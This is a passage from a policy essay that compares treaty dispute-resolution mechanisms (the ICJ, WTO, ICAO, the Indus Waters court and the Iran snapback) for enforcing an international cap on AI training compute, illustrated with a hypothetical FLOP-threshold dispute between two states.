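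The judge would need a way to compare the two possible mistakes. On a simple calculation, a halt is worthwhile if

p × D > (1 − p) × H

where p is the probability that the run is dangerous, D is the damage a halt would prevent and H is the cost of a mistaken halt. Suppose H is $48 million, the cost of idling 100,000 chips for ten days. If the possible damage is $10 billion, a halt is worthwhile when p exceeds about 0.5 percent. If the damage is $100 million, p must exceed about 32 percent. For a model already in wide use, H is much larger. At $1 billion, the threshold for preventing $10 billion of damage rises to about 9 percent.

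These figures are only illustrative, and nobody can estimate D with much confidence, but the calculation shows why a tribunal should not require B to prove its case before ordering a halt. A 5 percent chance of a very serious accident may justify a short halt, but it is far too low to support a finding that A broke the treaty.

A tribunal that declines to order a halt can still warn the respondent that it continues at its own risk. The ICJ did this in the Pulp Mills case in 2006, when it voted fourteen to one against stopping construction. The warning had little effect on Uruguay, since its mill stayed open. A warning to an AI company would matter more if the treaty already required companies to delete any model trained in violation of the cap, however much the model had cost.

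### Recommendations and binding orders

A tribunal that can only recommend is the easiest for governments to accept, and its advice may give a government an excuse to back down. But if A ignores the advice, B can do little except apply political pressure or take its own countermeasures, which under MIRI's draft could include sabotage.

A binding order gives B a clearer legal right, and states have complied with most ICJ judgments. *Compliance with ICJ/PCIJ Decisions on Territorial, River, and Maritime Issues* counts 29 decisions by the ICJ and its predecessor on territory, rivers and maritime borders. States carried out 25 of them, and another three after an appeal. Across all subjects, the record is weaker. According to Colter Paulson's figures, cited by Garay and colleagues, states fully complied with 80 percent of decisions from 1946 to 1987 and 60 percent from 1987 to 2004.

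In *Patience and Perseverance*, Webb looks at 20 final judgments from roughly the past decade. She classes five as fully obeyed, four as partly obeyed and four as not obeyed. Another five required no action, and she could not classify the remaining two. Of the 13 judgments in the first three groups, states fully obeyed 38 percent and at least partly obeyed 69 percent. With so few cases, two or three different outcomes would change these percentages a lot.

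The number of rulings counted as obeyed also depends on when the count is made. After losing *Corfu Channel*, Albania owed Britain about £844,000 and did not settle the debt until the 1990s. Uganda, by contrast, paid the first $65 million installment of its compensation to the Democratic Republic of the Congo on schedule in 2022. Webb's examples suggest states find it easier to pay a fixed sum than to change a policy they care about. She counts the whaling judgment among those not obeyed because Japan replaced its condemned programme with a new one.

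Border disputes are a poor guide to how states would respond to rulings on AI. Neighboring states often want a settled border so that fishermen and oil companies can work, and many agree to go to court together. A government that thinks a model is vital to its security wants to keep it, so an order to delete the model would be closer to the orders that states have ignored. The Security Council has the power to enforce ICJ judgments but has never used it.

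Garay and colleagues argue that states owe compliance with the Court's judgments to every other state, so any state may take countermeasures against a state that refuses to comply. They acknowledge objections that this could lead to chaos and would favor powerful countries. Even if that theory is not accepted, drafters of an AI treaty can write that a final ruling entitles every member to stop selling chips to the losing state until it complies.

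### Snapback in the Iran nuclear deal

The third option is a penalty that takes effect unless governments vote to stop it. The best-known example is the "snapback" in the 2015 deal under which Iran limited its nuclear program in return for sanctions relief. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* endorsed the deal and contains both sets of rules.

A government with a complaint first took it to a commission of the deal's participants, which had 15 days to resolve it. Foreign ministers, a three-member advisory board or both then had another 15 days, and the commission had up to five days to consider the board's non-binding opinion. After these 35 days, a government that was still dissatisfied could notify the Security Council of "significant non-performance". The resolution made the Council vote on whether to continue the sanctions relief, so a veto would bring the sanctions back.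 Under the normal procedure, the Council would have had to vote to impose sanctions, and Russia or China could have vetoed them.

| Time after notification | What the resolution requires | What happened in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A participant reports what it believes is significant non-performance | France, Germany and the UK did so on 28 August |
| After 10 days | The Council's president proposes continuing the relief if no member has | South Korea, as president, did so on 8 September |
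| Within 30 days | The Council votes | On 19 September, 4 members voted for, 9 against and 2 abstained |
| Midnight GMT after the thirtieth day | The old sanctions return unless the Council has voted to continue the relief | By the European count, they returned on 28 September |

The proposal fell five votes short of the nine required, so it failed without a veto. A Russian and Chinese draft to extend the deal for six months failed by the same margin on 26 September, according to Security Council Report's *Vote on a Draft Resolution to Delay the "Snapback" of UN Sanctions* (2025). The three European governments had cited a stockpile of enriched uranium more than 40 times the deal's limit.

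China, Iran and Russia rejected the procedure as void. Their representatives, Fu, Iravani and Polyanskiy, argued in their *Letter dated 18 October 2025* that the Europeans had not completed the deal's dispute process and had stopped keeping their own commitments. Sedehi (2026), in *UN Sanctions on Iran*, adds a third objection, that the Europeans had not negotiated in good faith.

The argument about the dispute process is the strongest because the resolution and the deal annexed to it differ. Paragraph 37 of the deal requires the notice to describe the complainant's good-faith efforts to exhaust the process. Paragraph 11 of the resolution requires only a notification, and the paragraph before it "encourages" participants to use the deal's procedures. Britain's ambassador relied on paragraph 11, as Mishra (2025) reports in *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*.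 The Europeans could also say that they had started the process in January 2020. Iran Watch's *JCPOA Dispute Resolution Mechanism* shows that the participants extended the process's first deadline three weeks later without setting a new one. The Europeans had earlier made much the same argument against Iran, that it could not reduce its compliance without going through the dispute process.

The second objection is weaker. Sedehi notes that the ICJ has repeatedly declined to treat an applicant's own misconduct as grounds for dismissing a case at an early stage, though it has left open whether such misconduct could matter later. On balance, the Europeans have the better reading of the resolution, which controls the sanctions. No court has ruled on the question. The drafters could have prevented the dispute by stating in one place whether the earlier steps were compulsory.

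Although Russia and China could not stop the sanctions from returning, they could block much of the enforcement. The sanctions committee decides by consensus, so any member can stop it from listing a new company or even adopting an agenda. The Council never approved the members of its expert panel. On 17 September 2026, Russia and China vetoed a resolution to extend the panel's mandate, according to the Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). Western governments consider the sanctions still in force, while Russia maintains that they ended with Resolution 2231 in October 2025.

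The penalty also put inspections at risk. Iran and the IAEA had agreed in September 2025 on terms for resuming them, but Iran moved to suspend that agreement once the sanctions returned, as the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* reports. An AI treaty should keep inspections separate from the benefits a member can lose as a penalty, so that an accused member has less excuse to shut inspectors out.

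Drafters who want to copy snapback would need to change it in other ways too. A participant could trigger it by believing that Iran had broken the deal, without any independent finding. A treaty between the United States and China would need an independent finding first, as it would with reverse consensus. Snapback also penalized only Iran. Even if Iran had complained to the Council about European conduct, the vote would have been on sanctions against Iran. Similarly, if an AI treaty eased controls on chip exports to China in return for a cap, restoring those controls would punish China for exceeding the cap but would not penalize an American company that did the same.

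Snapback was also all or nothing, and the Europeans used it 51 days before it was due to expire on 18 October 2025. A treaty could avoid such pressure with penalties that increase in stages, starting with a ban on new chip sales, and with a trigger that lasts as long as the cap.

### Leaving the treaty to escape a ruling

Governments sometimes respond to an unwelcome judgment by leaving the court's jurisdiction. In 2004 Mexico won a case at the ICJ over the rights of its citizens on death row in the United States. The next year the United States withdrew from the protocol that had allowed the Court to hear the case. It remained bound by the judgment, but in 2008 Texas executed one of the prisoners, José Medellín, without the review the Court had required.

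Colombia acted faster, denouncing the treaty on which the case was based eight days after the ICJ awarded Nicaragua a large area of sea that Colombia claimed, on 19 November 2012. The treaty required a year's notice for withdrawal. Nicaragua filed two more cases during that year, the second on the day before it ended, and the Court held in 2016 that it could hear both. The notice period therefore protected Nicaragua's right to sue, although Nicaragua later won only one of the cases.

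The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal. North Korea gave notice in March 1993, suspended it with one day left, and announced in January 2003 that it needed to wait only that last day. Other governments never agreed on whether it had validly left. An AI treaty should provide that a suspended notice lapses, so that a government that later decides to withdraw must give the full notice again.

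The obligations that continue during the notice period matter more than its length. In three months, A's cluster could complete seven runs of 10²⁶ operations, so the cap and inspections must apply until the last day. The treaty should also let the tribunal rule on anything A did before it left, even if B files the case afterwards, because B may not discover a hidden run until then. General treaty law preserves obligations that arose before withdrawal, but it does not guarantee that a court can still hear a case about them.

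None of these rules can force a government to comply once it has decided to ignore the treaty. Drafters can make withdrawal more damaging, for example by requiring, as a condition of chip sales, that the buyer return or disable the chips if it withdraws while a case is pending. A government that already makes its own chips would lose little, and one that depends on imports might refuse to join on those terms.

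## One threshold dispute run through five procedures

In this hypothetical dispute, States A and B belong to a treaty with the 10²⁴ FLOP cap that Scher and colleagues proposed, and both sit on its governing council. A reports that a company on its territory trained a model with 9.8 × 10²³ FLOP, a figure based on 40 percent chip utilization. B puts utilization at 45 percent and also counts the two days the same chips spent generating training data. B complains on the day training ends, and the company plans to release the model a month later.

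A prevails only if it wins on both points. Counting the data generation would by itself raise A's total to about 1.12 × 10²⁴, and assuming 45 percent utilization alone would raise it to about 1.10 × 10²⁴. If B is right about both, the total is about 1.26 × 10²⁴.

The table applies each procedure as it works today, so the WTO has no appeal judges. For snapback, it assumes that the treaty relaxed export controls on chips and that a complaint can restore them.

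| | MIRI council | ICAO-style council | WTO-style panel | Indus-style expert and court | Snapback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides the utilization rate? | A and B, by consensus | The council's other members | The panel, with expert advice | The neutral expert | Nobody |
| Who decides whether data generation counts? | A and B, by consensus | The council's other members, then an appeal court | The panel | The court | Nobody |
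| Can A block the result? | Yes, with its vote | No, but an appeal can suspend it | Yes, by appealing | No, but it can cause long delays | No |
| First ruling on the written deadlines | No deadline | No deadline | About 11 months | No fixed deadline | No ruling, but a penalty after about 65 days |
| First ruling in past practice | No cases | 38 months | 14 to 39 months | 21 months or more from the expert, almost three years from the court | No ruling, but a penalty after more than five years |
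| What happens to the model meanwhile? | Release goes ahead unless A agrees to stop it | Release goes ahead | Release goes ahead | Release goes ahead unless the court restricts it | Release goes ahead |

The times from past practice are rough. The ICAO figure comes from one case, over Flight MH17. The WTO range is the time taken by the ten panels that Bacchus and Lester listed as the most recent in 2019, plus two months for consultations. Most of these disputes were far more complicated than an argument over one training run, so a compute case might go faster, although A would have the same opportunities to delay it.

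### Deciding the two questions

The MIRI draft, by Scher and colleagues, has the best tools for measuring utilization. Article VII lets the technical staff rerun declared workloads to check that a company described them accurately. The staff could repeat an hour of the training on the same chips and time it. If they measured 45 percent, A might still be right, because an hour's rerun would leave out any stoppages. Chips that worked at 45 percent but stood idle for 37 of the run's 336 hours, while engineers fixed faults, would average 40 percent over the two weeks. The company's logs would show whether that happened. But the staff can only report their findings to a council on which A has a veto.

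A neutral expert could take the same measurement and bind both governments with the result. An ICAO-style council would probably adopt its staff's figure, and a WTO-style panel would have to find experts first. Snapback requires no measurement, because B only has to report what it believes is "significant non-performance", and nobody would rule on whether an excess of 10 or 12 percent was significant.

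The question about data generation is legal, and A can draw on a second definition besides that of a training run. Scher and colleagues list "data generation" in their definition of the methods used to create frontier models, but not among the processes that count as training. A would argue that the drafters had data generation in mind and left it out of the cap on purpose. B would reply that the list shows they considered it part of building a model. A's argument is stronger because the cap applies to training runs, not to every method a developer uses.

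An ICAO-style council might divide along political lines on this point, but appeal judges could correct its reading of the text. Under the Indus pattern, the court's answer would also bind the experts in later cases, so it would settle the question for future runs. Dividing the work carries a risk, however, because an expert's decision on a matter outside the expert's competence has no binding effect, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration. If the expert added the data generation to the total and the court later held that this was a legal question, the governments could dispute which part of the total was still binding.

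The voting method could even change the winner. Suppose one member of a three-person panel believes utilization was 45 percent but would not count the data generation. The second accepts 40 percent but would count it. The third agrees with A on both points, accepting 40 percent and excluding the data generation. Two of the three therefore think the run exceeded the cap, so B wins if the panel votes on the outcome. If it votes on each question separately, A wins both by two to one, and the official total is 9.8 × 10²³. Splitting the questions between an expert and a court has the same effect as separate votes. A treaty should specify which method applies, because judges who already know one another's views could otherwise pick the method that produces the winner they prefer.

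### Blocking and delay

The MIRI procedure starts the fastest of the five, because A must answer B within five days. After that, the Council has no deadline and A can vote against a finding, so the procedure may never finish.

In the ICAO-style council, A cannot vote, but it could appeal twice. It might first claim that B's real grievance was commercial and that the council had no power to hear it. The Chicago Convention does not clearly provide for an appeal on jurisdiction alone, according to a working paper published by ICAO, but the ICJ has accepted such appeals since 1972. The paper also describes how the Council actively helps the parties negotiate. This help might produce a settlement, but it would also let A prolong the case by seeming ready to talk.

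A WTO-style panel would probably give B a reasoned decision, but A could stop it from taking effect by appealing. Adding appeal judges would close that loophole but wouldn't make the panel any faster.

Under the Indus pattern, much of the delay comes from getting started. The World Bank's fact sheet states that the expert must decide "as soon as possible", which sets no date. Raymond Lafitte took 21 months to decide the dispute over the Baglihar dam. The World Bank appointed Michel Lino on 13 October 2022, but he and both governments took almost seven months to sign his terms of retainer, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's record. By July 2026 he had revised his timetable ten times, and he now expects to finish 57 months after his appointment. An AI treaty could save at least the first seven months by putting experts under contract before any dispute arises.

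On 15 May 2026 the Indus court ruled on how to calculate a plant's maximum storage, a question close to that of what counts towards a compute cap. Its hearing on the second phase of the merits had ended on 3 February, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Court of Arbitration Concludes Its Hearing for the Second Phase on the Merits* (2026). The court took only a little over three months to rule after the hearing, but almost ten years had passed since Pakistan filed the case.

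A might also try to keep the data generation question away from the court by refusing to agree that a dispute exists. Jamaica Gleaner's article argues that the Indus treaty allows this unless the expert declares a dispute. The Indus court disagreed, but a new treaty should settle the point.

A cannot stop snapback, because a vote to continue the relief would need B's support. The 65 days in the table are the 35 days of the Iran deal's dispute process plus the 30 days before sanctions returned. The European governments started that process in January 2020 but did not notify the Security Council until August 2025, so how quickly the penalty came depended almost entirely on when they chose to trigger snapback.

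### The model while the case continues

The company plans to release the model in a month, so even the fastest of these procedures would probably rule too late. At first, B cares most about whether anybody can hold the model back.

Under MIRI's proposal, technical staff can pause a training run if they see worrying capabilities, but this run has already ended. They can also require the owner of AI chips to switch them off if the staff cannot verify that nobody is using the chips for prohibited activities. This could stop the company from running the model on those chips, but either Council member can veto the staff's decisions, and A presumably would veto this one.

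Under the ICAO rules, an appeal suspends most Council decisions, but not a decision that an airline is breaking the convention. If an AI treaty copied this distinction, an appeal would suspend a ruling that A had failed to enforce the cap, but not a ruling that A's company had broken it. B would therefore have to direct its complaint at the company if it wanted the ruling to stay in force during an appeal. Even then, the company could use the model until the council ruled. A WTO-style panel has no power to order a halt, and snapback restores controls on chips, which the company may already have enough of.

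The Indus treaty lets its court act earlier. In 2011, during the Kishenganga case, the judges let India continue most of its construction at its own risk but barred permanent works that might prevent the river from returning to its natural channel. According to the *Award in the Arbitration regarding the Indus Waters Kishenganga*, the treaty's test is whether a measure is "necessary", and Pakistan did not have to show urgency and irreparable injury as it would at the ICJ. That less demanding test would help B, because A's best argument against a halt is that a model in storage has not harmed anyone yet.

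The court's order on the Ratle dam was also narrow, and restricted concrete work on only two parts of the plant. Nukta's *Hague court tells India to abide by Indus Waters Treaty* (2026) reports that the judges refused to affirm that India was building at its own risk, or to order India back into full compliance while they considered the treaty's status. A similar order against A could let the company keep and study the model, but stop it from releasing copies or training the model further.

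The order would have to come much sooner than it did in the Ratle case, though. The hearing on interim measures in that case lasted three days and ended on 28 April 2026, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Court of Arbitration Concludes Its Hearing for the Phase on Interim Measures* (2026). The judges issued their order on 31 August, 125 days later. In that time A's company could have released the model and completed eight more two-week runs. India did not attend the hearing and rejected the order, as Ahmed and Saaliq reported, so a faster order alone would not have solved the problem.

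### If the dispute is about an evaluation

In a variant of this dispute, A concedes that the data generation counts and that the total was 1.12 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but the treaty allows a run above the cap if the developer has adequately evaluated the model's dangers. A's company tested whether the model could help 12 volunteers work through a pathogen protocol, and none of them succeeded. B argues that this evaluation was inadequate.

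This change weakens the Indus pattern the most. In the compute dispute, the expert could report a total for each reading of the treaty and let the court choose between the readings, but the expert and the court could each claim the authority to decide whether 12 volunteers were enough. Lino took almost 27 months from his appointment to rule on his own competence, even though the Indus treaty listed the technical questions he could decide. A dispute over "adequate" would give A much stronger grounds for arguing that the case was before the wrong body.

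An ICAO-style council would also handle a dispute over an evaluation less well than one over a compute figure. Delegates can compare a compute figure with a counting rule, and a delegate who voted against clear evidence would at least look partisan. With an evaluation, nearly any delegate could find a respectable reason to vote with an ally. Appeal judges would have trouble correcting such votes unless the council explained what it thought an adequate evaluation had to show.

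Under the MIRI procedure, before training begins, B can veto an exemption from the cap if it distrusts the evidence, but after the run, A can veto a finding that the evaluation was inadequate.

The technical staff can at least test the model themselves under Article XIII, so B would not have to rely on the company. But Scher and colleagues' articles seem to conflict over how much B may see. Article X requires the staff to give the United States and China everything they receive or generate. Article XIII provides only that the staff "may" give governments a summary of the results, and it lets B examine the model only if the model's owner agrees. The draft also does not specify that failing these tests is a violation, since the tests' stated purpose is to show whether the thresholds need to change.

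A WTO-style panel loses the least, because WTO panels have already reviewed governments' risk assessments. It could ask whether the company had a sound reason for using 12 volunteers, and it wouldn't have to decide whether the model was dangerous. However, the WTO's tolerance for minority scientific opinions would help A.

Snapback involves no ruling on either compute or evaluations, but it would be much easier to abuse in a dispute about evaluations. Other governments can check an accusation about compute against the number of chips and the length of the run. But B could sincerely believe that almost any evaluation was inadequate, so A's company could never be sure it had done enough to avoid the penalty.

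In all five procedures, an order to preserve the model, the logs and the test records should come on the first day. A tribunal can order better tests later only if the company has kept the version it tested, including any copy without safeguards. The preservation order would burden A very little.

### Questions for judging a dispute clause

Anyone judging a draft clause could ask:

- Can the accused state vote on its own case? On MIRI's Council, A could block a finding even if the technical staff had measured an excess.
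- Who decides the facts, who decides what the words mean, and who decides which kind of question it is? The Indus-style expert and court could both claim the power to decide whether the evaluation was adequate.
- Do the judges vote on each question or on the result? The same three panelists could rule for A or for B.
- Is there a deadline for the ruling itself, including the time it takes to appoint and contract the judges? A has five days to reply under MIRI's draft, but the Council can take forever.
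- Does a ruling take effect if the loser appeals? A could suspend an ICAO-style decision and bury a WTO-style report.
- Can someone freeze the model and preserve the evidence within days? The company could release its model before any of the five bodies ruled.
- Does a penalty require an independent finding? Under snapback, B's belief would be enough.
- If the clause covers evaluations, does the treaty specify what they must show and who may repeat them? Otherwise A could defend a trial of 12 volunteers, and B might never get to test the model.
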